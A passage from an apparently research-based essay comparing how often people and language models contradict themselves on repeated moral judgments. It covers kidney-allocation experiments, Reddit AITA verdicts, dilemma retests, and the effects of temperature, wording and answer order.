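| Total | | | | +0.3 |

With a total of 0.3, the participant chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 57%. A second participant who cares twice as much about crime has a total of 1.9 and chooses A 87% of the time. In an easy pair, where one patient has no criminal record, a child, no history of drinking and two more decades to gain, the first participant's total is 4.9, and they choose that patient 99% of the time. The same person can therefore be almost perfectly consistent on one pair and choose almost at random on another, with no change in their weights.

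As predicted, people were steadier on the contested pairs in the second experiment when the gap between the two patients' priority scores was larger (rank correlation .54). The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much. One of the easy pairs, like the contested pairs, differed on all five features, and people were 99% stable on it.

The analysis uses the same formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, so halving all the weights has the same effect as doubling the temperature. A participant who answers erratically will therefore get small weights on everything, which makes every pair look like a close call for them. It would then be circular to explain the erratic answers by how close the pairs look. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size. But they estimated the weights from all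 of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs whose stability they wanted to explain.

Keswani and colleagues avoided the second problem by estimating the weights only from the pairs that didn't repeat, though they don't describe any rescaling. They found the same link between close calls and wavering in a much larger sample. Since the two analyses have different weaknesses, the link is probably real.

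Random noise would also make people waver more on decisions they find hard, although Keswani and colleagues take this link as evidence that instability isn't just noise. If a bathroom scale is off by up to a kilogram each time, it will always show that a 20-kilogram suitcase is heavier than a 10-kilogram one, but it will often get the order wrong for two suitcases that weigh nearly the same. The link rules out the kind of noise where people press the wrong button regardless of the question, but not noise in how they compare the patients.

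### Do the weights change?

Keswani and colleagues recruited people through the survey company Qualtrics for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. Each session again had 60 pairs, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The patients now differed on up to eight features, because the researchers added the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney and used all four of drinking, crime, weight and working hours.

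The researchers varied how evenly matched the patients were. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Participants departed from their usual choice in between 6 and 20% of answers, depending on the pair, and were most consistent on the easiest pairs. Someone who answered the same pair six times by tossing a coin would average 34%, so 20% is more than half the rate expected by chance.

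People who took more features into account also wavered more. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each person spread weight across features, with zero meaning that the person decided on one feature alone. Going from one feature to two equally important ones, or from two to four, was associated with about 8 points less stability. Each extra feature may be one more thing to weigh differently next time, or people who have no clear view may look at everything.

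Both teams tested whether participants' weights changed between sessions, as they would if people were revising their views. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two sessions' models made the same choice. In the second experiment, Boerstler and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed 80% of the time. To see how much disagreement comes from having only 60 answers to learn from, they simulated a participant who always applied the same rule, and that participant's models agreed 89% of the time. They conclude that real participants may change how they decide from one session to the next.

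That doesn't follow, because the invented participant never wavered. Noisy answers would make the fitted models disagree even if the person's weights stayed the same for the two weeks. A fairer comparison would use an invented participant with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise.

The same problem makes people seem to agree with themselves less than they do. Surprisingly, models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. But the researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, and the models of the same person on one session each, which gave them far less data to learn from.

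A better clue is whether sessions further apart agree less. If people's views changed gradually, sessions a week apart would differ more than sessions a day or two apart, but if the cause were constant noise, the difference would be the same. In the larger study, agreement did fall as the gap grew, but the correlation was only −.12, so this drift explains very little of the disagreement.

### Simplifiers and waverers

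To see who drifted and how, Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and once by how stable their fitted models were.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people: relied increasingly on their most important feature | 49 people: same trend, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable answers | 55 people: used many features throughout, with little change | 153 people: used the most features, with weights that moved around |

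The people in the top row used fewer features as the sessions went on. This is the most orderly change in either study, and it could be an improvement, since someone who has judged a hundred pairs may have worked out what matters to them. But Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants may also have been tired and looked at only one or two features to save effort.

Participants' own ratings hint at which explanation is right. At the end of the fifth session, they rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the steadier participants tended to report being influenced by more features than their choices reflected. If they had decided that the other features didn't matter, we might expect them to have said so. This is weak evidence, because it relies on self-reports and the differences between groups were barely significant.

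More importantly, the simplifiers were the people whose answers changed least, so their reason for simplifying, whatever it was, can't explain most of the wavering. Most of the wavering came from the people in the bottom row, who showed no comparable trend.

The largest group in that row did appear to change their weights a lot. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (.74) between the number of sessions and how far these people's weights had moved. But they measured movement by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next. That total can't go down, so it would rise even for somebody whose weights varied randomly around the same average. The total also rose faster for this group than for the others, which is stronger evidence, though noisy answers would have that effect too. This group also answered faster than the other waverers, so haste may play some part in their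 case even if it doesn't in general.

### What kind of wavering is it?

People's answers may vary across repetitions for at least four reasons. They may hold steady views that the survey records badly. They may have a steady preference but apply it with some random error. They may have no settled preference. Or they may be changing their minds for good reasons.

The last of these has the least support, since much of the change in the dilemma study was short-lived. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, offer a neat way to tell lasting changes from temporary ones. If people update their views, each answer starts from the previous one:

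*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

where *v*ₜ is whatever is new at time *t*. If they have a fixed baseline *U* instead, each answer is the baseline plus a temporary disturbance:

*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

If people update, those who said B and then A should be more likely to say A the third time than those who said A and then B, because A is their latest view. If they have a baseline, both groups should be equally likely to say A. Kiley and Vaisey applied a model of this kind to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in a large American survey, and found that most changes didn't last. Lasting changes were more common among younger people and for public behaviour such as going to church. Anyone with the kidney data could learn more about changes of mind by running the same test on the repeated pairs than by looking at the stability percentages.

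Bad measurement is a better explanation, but not if it means misclicks. People used the same screen for the easy pairs, yet departed from their usual answer on only about 1% of them. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, participants also had to confirm every choice, and they took back fewer than 2% of them. Careless reading is harder to rule out. In the easy pairs, nearly every feature favoured the same patient, so someone who glanced at a single line would usually have chosen that patient anyway. In a contested pair, their choice would depend on which line they glanced at. However, if careless reading were the cause, the unusual answers should have been quick, when in fact they were slow.

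Some evidence also suggests that moral views themselves fluctuate. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, gave 80 students the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in under half an hour, and analysed the 66 who passed the attention checks. The students answered by moving a slider, so some shifts were bound to come from imprecise movements, but those shifts should have been unrelated to the topic of the question. A model in which answers about harm and fairness shifted separately from answers about loyalty, authority and purity fitted the data slightly better than one with a single source of noise. The shifts were small, but the students had received no new information, so if the result holds up, people's values can vary a little from one minute to the next.

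It is hard to say what "measurement error" means here. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) notes that economists often use "measurement noise" and "decision noise" interchangeably. In Koriat and Adiv's model, the survey works perfectly and the error comes from respondents, who take a small sample of their own considerations and sometimes get an unrepresentative one.

The remaining explanations are that people apply a steady preference with noise or that they have no settled preference. Baselines don't distinguish between these because, as Kiley and Vaisey point out, their second equation also fits people who have no real opinion and answer more or less at random. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may have been breaking ties in the kidney pairs.

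But someone who is indifferent should choose each patient about half the time, and most people who wavered didn't. In the table of contested pairs, about three quarters of those who varied at all still gave their usual answer at least 70% of the time. Only about 15% of participants fell below 70%, whereas nearly everyone would have if they had tossed a coin twenty times instead. Some of the others may have been indifferent and stuck to one answer out of habit or because they remembered it, although the researchers shuffled the patients and features to prevent this. Still, only a minority seem to have been totally indifferent, and most people who wavered had a preference, usually a fairly strong one.

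*Time Will Tell* (2018) explains that choices alone can't establish what a person prefers, because their most frequent answer can differ from their average preference. Someone might usually lean slightly towards patient A but occasionally feel strongly that patient B should come first because B has children. They might choose A 60% of the time even though, averaged over all occasions, they favour B. The paper shows that response times can help, because people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better. In this example, the choices of A would be slow and the choices of B fast. In the kidney experiments, by contrast, people gave their usual answers faster. Boerstler and colleagues didn't run the formal test, but this suggests that the usual answer is the preferred one in most cases.

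If so, asking more than once helps. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the other answer in 14% of single surveys. If researchers ask three times and take the majority answer, they will get the wrong one only about 5% of the time, provided the person's answers are independent of each other. Repetition won't help with the minority who are close to 50–50, because they may not have a preference. A survey could identify these people by letting them say that they can't decide, which neither kidney study did.

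## How much do models vary when asked the same moral question again?

Language models usually repeat their verdict when asked exactly the same moral question twice, but some do so more reliably than others. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Retests of people have barely covered everyday judgments like these.

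Four models judged every post three times at a temperature of 0.4. They chose from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

| Model | Same verdict in all three runs | Pairwise disagreement | Average normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | about 3% | .043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% | about 4% | .055 |
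| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.2% | about 7% | .093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% | about 9% | .157 |

The third column puts the results on the common scale. When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so pairwise disagreement is about two thirds of the share of posts that weren't unanimous. (It is slightly higher if some posts got three different verdicts, which was rare.)

The last column comes from a separate test, in which each model judged 200 of the posts 15 times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva summarised the 15 answers with normalized entropy, which measures how widely they spread across the available verdicts:

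NE = −(1 / ln *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

*K* is the number of possible verdicts, five, and *p*ₖ is the share of answers that went to verdict *k*. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five verdicts. If a model blames the other person 12 times and blames no one 3 times, the shares are .8 and .2, so the sum is −(.8 ln .8 + .2 ln .2) = .50. Dividing by ln 5, which is 1.61, gives .31.

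One odd answer out of 15 gives .15, so DeepSeek's average of .157 could mean that it gave about one odd answer on every post, or that it split 12–3 on half of the posts and never varied on the rest. Either way, at least 13% of its pairs of answers would disagree, compared with 9% in the three-run test. The 200 posts may have been harder than average.

Newer models have superseded all four of these, as well as the models in earlier work. Scherrer and colleagues' 2023 survey of models' moral beliefs, for example, is now mainly of historical interest.

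### The same prompt, weeks later

Haonan Huang's more recent *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tested ten models on 20 dilemmas about sacrifice, redistribution and assisted dying. Huang mainly studied how the form of a question affects the answer, but he also sent three of the models thousands of identical prompts again days or weeks later. The temperature was 1 and the models did not reason before answering.

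| Model | Time between answers | Pairs compared | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% |

These figures already come from comparing pairs of answers, so pairwise disagreement is 1.2%, 2.5% and 14.4%. They exclude the roughly a fifth to a quarter of pairs in which either answer was a refusal or unreadable. Luna, the only one of the three models released in 2026, was the least repeatable, so newer models aren't necessarily more consistent.

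Luna's answers don't seem to have drifted. Answers collected about two weeks apart agreed 85.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a much smaller set collected about three days apart. If its behaviour had been changing gradually, the longer gap should have produced more disagreement. Its average position across the dilemmas also moved by only .001 on a scale from −1 to 1, although, as with people, the average can stay stable while many individual answers change.

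Huang also had models rate how acceptable each course of action was, usually four or five times per wording. This part covered all ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. In 40% of cases, a model gave exactly the same number every time, though this ranged from under 10% to nearly 80% across configurations. A changed rating matters less than a changed verdict, since a model that moves from 70 to 72 out of 100 hasn't reversed its judgment.

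### Do models also vary most on close calls?

People waver mostly on the cases they find close, and models seem to do the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote each post in several ways without changing the underlying conflict, and checked whether the verdict changed. The more a model's verdicts varied across identical copies of a post, the more likely it was to change its verdict when the post was rewritten. The correlations ranged from .23 for GPT-4.1 to .49 for DeepSeek (the paper's abstract gives higher figures, .37 to .71). When normalized entropy, a measure of the variation across identical copies, was around .05, the predicted chance of a changed verdict was 15 to 25%. When it was .4, the chance was 35 to 55%.

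Rewriting also changed some kinds of verdict more than others. It changed 54% of the verdicts that no one was at fault and 51% of those that everyone was, but only 9% of those that blamed the other person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that posts that received the first two verdicts are ambiguous. That may be right, but blaming the other person was also the most common verdict, at 56%. If anything made a model's answers drift towards its usual verdict, the rarer verdicts would change more often even if the posts were not ambiguous.

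A better test measures how close a case is without using the answers whose variation it is supposed to explain. Huang did this by subtracting a model's acceptability rating for one course of action from its rating for the other. The result, *θ*, is near 1 or −1 when the model strongly favours one side and near 0 when the case is close. He then fitted the model's yes-or-no answers with a formula much like the one for the kidney patients:

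*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*))

*P* is the chance of endorsing the first course of action, *m* is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and *s* is how gradually the answers change as *θ* changes. Suppose *m* is .1 and *s* is .2. In a clear case, where *θ* is .6, the form of the question makes little difference, and the model endorses the action 97% of the time under one form and 92% under the other. In a close case, where *θ* is 0, the figures are 62% and 38%, so changing the form reverses the model's usual answer.

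The fitted values of *s* ran from .03 to .95. When *s* is .03, a model with a *θ* of .1 picks the same side about 97% of the time, so hardly any case is close enough to produce variation. When *s* is .3, the same model picks that side only 58% of the time. Huang's fits pool many wordings, so they don't isolate sampling variation, but they show that a model's answers change most easily when its own ratings are nearly equal. These may not be the cases that people find close.

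Forced choices may also create some of the variation, as they may have done in the kidney experiments. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models on stories about two patients who need the same treatment, one of whom has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have caused the illness. The models could choose either patient or say the choice should be random. They mostly chose the random option, whereas most people favoured the patient who was less to blame. Without that option, some of the models might have picked a patient arbitrarily, though the experiment didn't test this.

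### Temperature, computing and updates

Neither van Nuenen and Sachdeva nor Huang varied temperature alone, but the temperature formula gives a rough estimate of its effect. The models in the Reddit study gave their verdict before their explanation, so the verdict was close to a single random draw. A model that splits 80–20 between two verdicts at a temperature of 0.4 would split about 64–36 at a temperature of 1, which would raise its pairwise disagreement from 32% to 46%. A model that splits 95–5 at a temperature of 1 would give the same verdict 99.9% of the time at 0.4. The models in the Reddit study would therefore probably have been less consistent at the temperature Huang used.

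Models differ greatly from each other even at the same temperature. All of Huang's models ran at a temperature of 1, but pairwise disagreement was twelve times as high for Luna as for Sonnet 4.5. The gap between a model's scores for the two answers matters more than temperature.

Rounding errors in the computation probably add very little variation at these temperatures. If "yes" and "no" have equal scores and rounding shifts the gap between them by .01, the chance of "yes" goes from 50% to 50.25%. Random sampling already makes half of all pairs of answers disagree in that case. Rounding matters more at a temperature of 0 or when a model reasons at length before answering. Neither study separately measured how rounding affects moral verdicts.

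Updates are harder to predict. Anthropic says it doesn't change the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) behind an existing model name, but the software around the model can change. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using matching prompts and the same model name. With reasoning turned off, the effect of printing the options in a different order fell from .18 to .09 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The difference between asking whether the model approved and asking whether it opposed stayed at .27. When set to reason a little, the model reasoned on 59% of runs in June and on none in August. By August, it had also started refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet.

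The estimate for the order effect is imprecise because it rests on 11 matched groups of prompts. It also doesn't show how many verdicts changed, and Huang couldn't tell which part of the system had changed. Only 2.5% of Haiku 4.5's readable answers and 1.2% of Sonnet 4.5's differed after several weeks, so the combined effect of updates, computing errors and random draws can't have been large for those models.

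A user who switches to a different model may see much more change. In the Reddit study, two models gave the same verdict on only 63 to 77% of posts, depending on the pair. Those were competing models, and successive versions from one company might agree more often. Even so, an application that replaces its model without telling users could change more verdicts than all other sources of run-to-run variation combined.

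### Steady until the question is reworded

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter. Their surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. After these edits, 7.5% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the original post.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after surface edits to be within the models' ordinary noise, because on average 8.3% of posts didn't get the same verdict in all three identical runs. But the 8.3% counts every post on which any of three runs disagreed, while the 7.5% compares one new verdict with a majority. If a model judged the original post a fourth time, its verdict would differ from the majority at most about 5.5% of the time (two thirds of 8.3%). For GPT-4.1 the limit is under 3%, yet surface edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts.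 So even trivial edits seem to have a small effect.

Changing how the story was told had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. A version that retold the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person" changed 27.3%. The other version kept the first person and mainly differed from the original in dropping the forum's slang and ending with "Am I at fault?" instead of "AITA". It changed 21.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call both point-of-view changes, but the second result suggests that much of the effect comes from no longer sounding like a Reddit post.

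Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and thought all of them preserved the central conflict, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a rewrite can still subtly change how responsible someone seems. Across all the rewrites, 58% of the changed verdicts were reversals, meaning the narrator switched between being to blame and not being to blame. The rest were smaller changes, such as from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone. Reversals made up 28% of GPT-4.1's changes, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

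Changing a single sentence sometimes changed the models' verdicts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, those three blamed him. Changes like this are harder to call inconsistent, because a narrator's confidence could be slight evidence of how he behaved.

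The instructions also affected the models' answers. Normally the models gave a verdict and then explained it. In one variation they had to explain first, and in another the same instructions were placed in the system prompt, a separate part of the input that developers use for standing instructions.

| Model | Identical prompt, at most | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
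|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 7% | 17% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 23% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 8% | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9% | 8% | 27% | 27% | 19% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when given the same prompt again, but moving its instructions changed more than a third of its verdicts. Repeating the prompt alone would not have revealed this sensitivity.

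The last two columns probably exaggerate the effect, because they cover 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of four of GPT-4.1's verdicts. That gives extra weight to the fragile verdicts, "everyone" and "no one", especially for GPT-4.1. The same applies to the headline result that any two of the structured sets of instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time across all 1,200 original and rewritten texts. On the 100 original posts, they agreed 72 to 78% of the time.

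With no instructions, the models blamed the narrator in 9% of cases instead of 38%, and mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts, a difficult task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time. But the two people agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain the fall from 38% to 9%. A model that blames people when asked for a verdict may rarely do so when someone just tells it their story.

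Moral questionnaires have similar problems. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and ran each test five times. Answers were mostly consistent under small rephrasings, but much less so when the answer scale was reversed. A model's scores on the morality questionnaire also didn't match the advice it gave about realistic dilemmas. Most of the models were small or are now outdated.

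### A model can contradict itself reliably

The clearest example comes from the same models that gave such repeatable answers over several weeks. Huang paired each dilemma's original yes-or-no question with one asking whether the model opposed the same action. A consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other.

| Model | Same answer to an identical prompt | Opposite answers to opposite questions |
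|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.6% | 60% |

Coin tosses would give opposite answers to the two questions half the time. Sonnet 4.5 did so only 17% of the time, because it said no to both questions in the other 83% of cases. This tendency also made it very repeatable. Luna was the least repeatable of the three models but contradicted itself least often when the question was reversed. Three models are too few to show that repeatability and coherence generally conflict, but they do show that a model can be repeatable without being coherent.

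Anthropic has since released newer versions of Sonnet, and some newer configurations do better. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning showed only small effects of wording and order, although this doesn't establish whether reasoning makes models steadier in general. Newer models still have the problem, however. On Huang's rating questions, wording accounted for about 90% of the spread between equivalent versions of a question in the median configuration, and chance differences between repetitions accounted for only about 10%.

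Repeating a prompt doesn't remove the bias its wording introduces, because that bias affects every answer. Suppose wording contributes 90 units of variance to a model's rating and chance contributes 10. Averaging ten answers to one wording reduces the total variance from 100 to 91. Averaging one answer to each of ten wordings reduces it to 10, if the wordings' biases are independent. The first method would also make the model look very consistent, because its ten answers would differ only by chance.

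## Are models steadier than people when both are measured alike?

Most retested models contradict themselves less often than people do when the prompt is identical each time. But people often see a slightly different layout on each repetition. The kidney experiments, for example, shuffled the patients and their features. Two of the steadiest models lose most of their advantage over people when the answer options swap places.

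### Putting the figures on one scale

Some studies report reversal rates, others the share of unanimous verdicts, and others response stability. Pairwise disagreement can stand in for all of them.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's reversal rate of 14% needs no conversion because it compares just two occasions. If "neither" also counts as an answer, the rate averages 25% and ranges from 12% for the surgeon who could harvest a patient's organs to 35% for the gas leak.

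When a model judges the same cases in three identical runs, any two runs disagree, on average, on about two thirds of the cases that lack a unanimous verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek V3 lacked a unanimous verdict in 13.4% of cases, so two of its runs would disagree on about 9% of all cases.

Response stability takes more care. If someone gives their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Stability on the contested kidney pairs averaged about 86%, which seems to imply 2 × .86 × .14, or 24%. But that is only right if everyone is equally stable. Suppose one person never varies and another is 72% stable. Their average is still 86%, but the first person's pairwise disagreement is zero and the second's is 40%, so the average is 20%. For a group whose stability has mean *m* and standard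 deviation *s*, the average pairwise disagreement is

2 × (*m*(1 − *m*) − *s*²)

Boerstler and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 14 points on the contested pairs, so the result is 2 × (.1204 − .0196), or 20%. On their easy pairs, the same formula gives about 1%. (Strictly, these results need multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per person, but with twenty answers that adds a point at most.)

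On the least stable pair in Keswani and colleagues' study, participants departed from their usual choice an average of 20% of the time. Without a standard deviation, this average gives only a range for pairwise disagreement, the chance that two answers from the same person differ. Pairwise disagreement would be 20% if 40% of participants answered by coin toss and the rest never varied, and 32% if everyone departed equally often. Each person gave only six to ten answers, so correcting for the small sample matters more here and widens the range to 22–38%.

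Comparing response stability without converting it would favour whoever answered fewer times. The "usual" answer is whichever one came up more often, so chance repeats always count towards stability, even for someone answering at random. Someone with a 60% chance of choosing patient A each time would average 76% stability over three answers but 62% over twenty. So a model tested three times would look steadier than an equally inconsistent person who answered twenty times.

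Unanimity has the opposite problem, because more repetitions give a respondent more chances to answer differently. The same 60–40 person would be unanimous 28% of the time over three answers and almost never over twenty.

| Respondent | Questions | Published figure | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Three easy kidney pairs | At least 99% stable | about 1% |
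| Koriat and Adiv | 48 attitudes | Repeated first answer 94% of the time | about 6% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Most stable kidney pair | 6% departed from usual choice | 7–14% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Six sacrificial dilemmas | 14% reversed | 14% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Three contested kidney pairs | 86–88% stable | about 20% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Least stable kidney pair | 20% departed from usual choice | 22–38% |
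| **Models** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Moral dilemmas | 98.8% same answer | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Moral dilemmas | 97.5% same answer | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reddit posts | 96.1% unanimous | about 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reddit posts | 93.8% unanimous | about 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Reddit posts | 90.2% unanimous | about 7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Reddit posts | 86.6% unanimous | about 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Moral dilemmas | 85.6% same answer | 14.4% |

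The models mostly look steadier than people. If participants had judged the contested kidney pairs only three times, they would have been unanimous about 70% of the time. On the Reddit posts, DeepSeek was unanimous 87% of the time and GPT-4.1 96%.

### Why the table isn't a fair contest

The rates at which people contradicted themselves in this table range from about 1% to as much as 38%, mostly because of which questions they were asked. Across Boerstler and colleagues' six repeated pairs, average disagreement was about 11%. If the researchers had used seven easy pairs for every three contested ones, the average would have been about 7%, the same as Qwen's on the Reddit posts. Nobody knows how often people would contradict themselves on those posts, many of which may be easy.

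The closest match is between the dilemmas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave to people and those *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* gave to models. Both sets include sacrificial dilemmas, although the second also covers redistribution and assisted dying, and in both studies the answers were days or weeks apart. People and Luna each reversed 14% of their judgments, while the two Claude models reversed far fewer. But without the "neither" option, people would probably have reversed at least 19%, which would make even Luna slightly steadier than they were.

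The models that judged Reddit posts chose among five verdicts, which left more room for inconsistency than a two-way choice. Random answers would differ 80% of the time with five equally likely options and 50% with two. Grouping the verdicts by whether they blame the narrator makes the comparison fairer. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote the posts, 28% of GPT-4.1's changed verdicts and 78% of Qwen's switched between blaming and not blaming the narrator. If the changes between identical runs follow the same pattern, grouping lowers pairwise disagreement to under 1% for GPT-4.1 and about 5% for Qwen. The five-verdict format therefore probably made the models look less steady than a yes-or-no question would have.

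Temperature alone can determine whether a model is steadier than a person. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 is as steady as a person who picks patient A 86% of the time, so that both have a pairwise disagreement of 24%. The model's disagreement would fall to 2% at the Reddit study's temperature of 0.4 and rise to 41% at a temperature of 2. The most useful temperature to test is probably the one the model's users get.

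The effect of time is harder to judge. Over a week, people's moods and circumstances can change, which should make them less consistent, but people may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants may have recognised the dilemmas despite the new names, because they saw them in the same order both times. A model that starts a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to remember. In both kidney studies, participants saw some pairs twice within a session and again in later sessions, so researchers could use the data to measure how much of people's inconsistency appears within minutes and how much takes days.

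Finally, the table compares individual models with averages over many people. Jung and colleagues note that researchers haven't settled whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. If a model counts as an individual, it makes sense to ask how many people are steadier than it is. A model that almost never varies on a contested kidney pair would be well within the human range, since on each pair at least a quarter of participants never varied. Far fewer participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

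The dilemma study can't show where a model would rank among people, because the measure is too coarse. With six dilemmas and one retest, a person's reversal rate can only be 0%, 17%, 33% and so on, and nearly half of the participants reversed none of their judgments.

### What happens when the options change places

If people slightly favour whichever patient is on the left, some of their inconsistency in the kidney experiments is a reaction to the layout. The models in the table saw exactly the same prompt each time, so a preference for one position would have made them look more consistent.

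Huang's data can be used to estimate how consistent the models would be with a shuffled layout. He asked the same yes-or-no questions with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said yes 21 percentage points less often when "yes" came first, and Claude Haiku 4.5 said it 33 points less often. For Luna, the gap was only about 5 points. A 21-point gap means that when the same question is asked in both orders, the two answers must disagree at least 21% of the time.

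If the order is random each time, half of all pairs will have the same order. Averaging the results for same-order and different-order pairs gives a minimum for each model.

| Model | Same order | Different orders | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | at least 21% | at least 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5% | at least 33% | at least 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.4% | at least 14% | at least 14% |

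When the layout was shuffled, people were inconsistent on average about 20% of the time on the contested kidney pairs and 11% over all six pairs. By this estimate, all three models are roughly as inconsistent as people, and Haiku may be less steady than Luna, though it had seemed much steadier.

These minimums are rough because they combine two parts of Huang's study, and the order effects for the two Claude models are based on fewer readable answers than he had planned. The questions also differ from the kidney pairs. But the two Claude models' low figures in the first column clearly depend on keeping the order fixed.

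This doesn't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning showed only small order effects, so if the order changed, it would probably keep more of any advantage it has on identical prompts. When the choice was easy, people still picked the same patient about 99% of the time with the layout shuffled.

### Studies that tested people and models together

None of the studies in the table retested people and models on the same moral questions. Jung and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by giving their questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 144 Americans as well as to the 17 models. Both groups answered each questionnaire in its original form and again with every statement reworded. For example, "Women are too easily offended" might become "Women have a tendency to be too quick to take offense." The researchers then counted how many answers stayed exactly the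 same.

On all three questionnaires, most models fell within the human range. The main exceptions were on the racism scale, where the two smallest Gemma 3 models fell below that range on all five runs and Llama 3.1 8B did so on three. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, models kept 41 to 85% of their answers. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, was the steadiest.

Models changed up to 59% of their answers, but that figure counts even a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" on the questionnaire's six-point scale. People changed 49% of their ratings on the seven-point dilemma scale when only the characters' names were different.

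The researchers used a lenient test for acceptable consistency. They rejected only scores that would be outliers among people, meaning scores that fell below the middle half of human scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle half. If the middle half of people kept between 55 and 75% of their answers, for example, the cutoff would be 55 − 1.5 × 20, or 25%, so a model could be much less consistent than almost everyone in the sample and still pass. The result is evidence that models aren't wildly less consistent than people, but it doesn't show that they are equally consistent.

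The design also doesn't separate changes caused by rewording from changes that would have happened anyway. Another part of the study offers a partial check for models, because it changed only the punctuation at the end of the prompt, from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 33% of its answers on the morality questionnaire after the new punctuation and only slightly more, 38%, after the statements were reworded. Gemma 3 12B changed 8% after the new punctuation and 59% after the rewording, so its changes were mostly reactions to the wording. The people never saw the same statement twice, so we can't tell which of these two models they resemble.

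People took both versions in one session, with only other tests in between. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that people may have remembered their first answers, which would make them look more consistent.

When the researchers reversed the order of the answer scale, they compared the models with a standard of keeping every answer, not with people, because they held that reversing a scale has little or no effect on human answers. Models kept between 40% and 72% of their answers to the morality questionnaire. But people don't keep all their answers even when the scale stays the same, so the fair standard would be the share they keep when it is reversed. The models might still do badly by that standard, especially Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism questionnaire.

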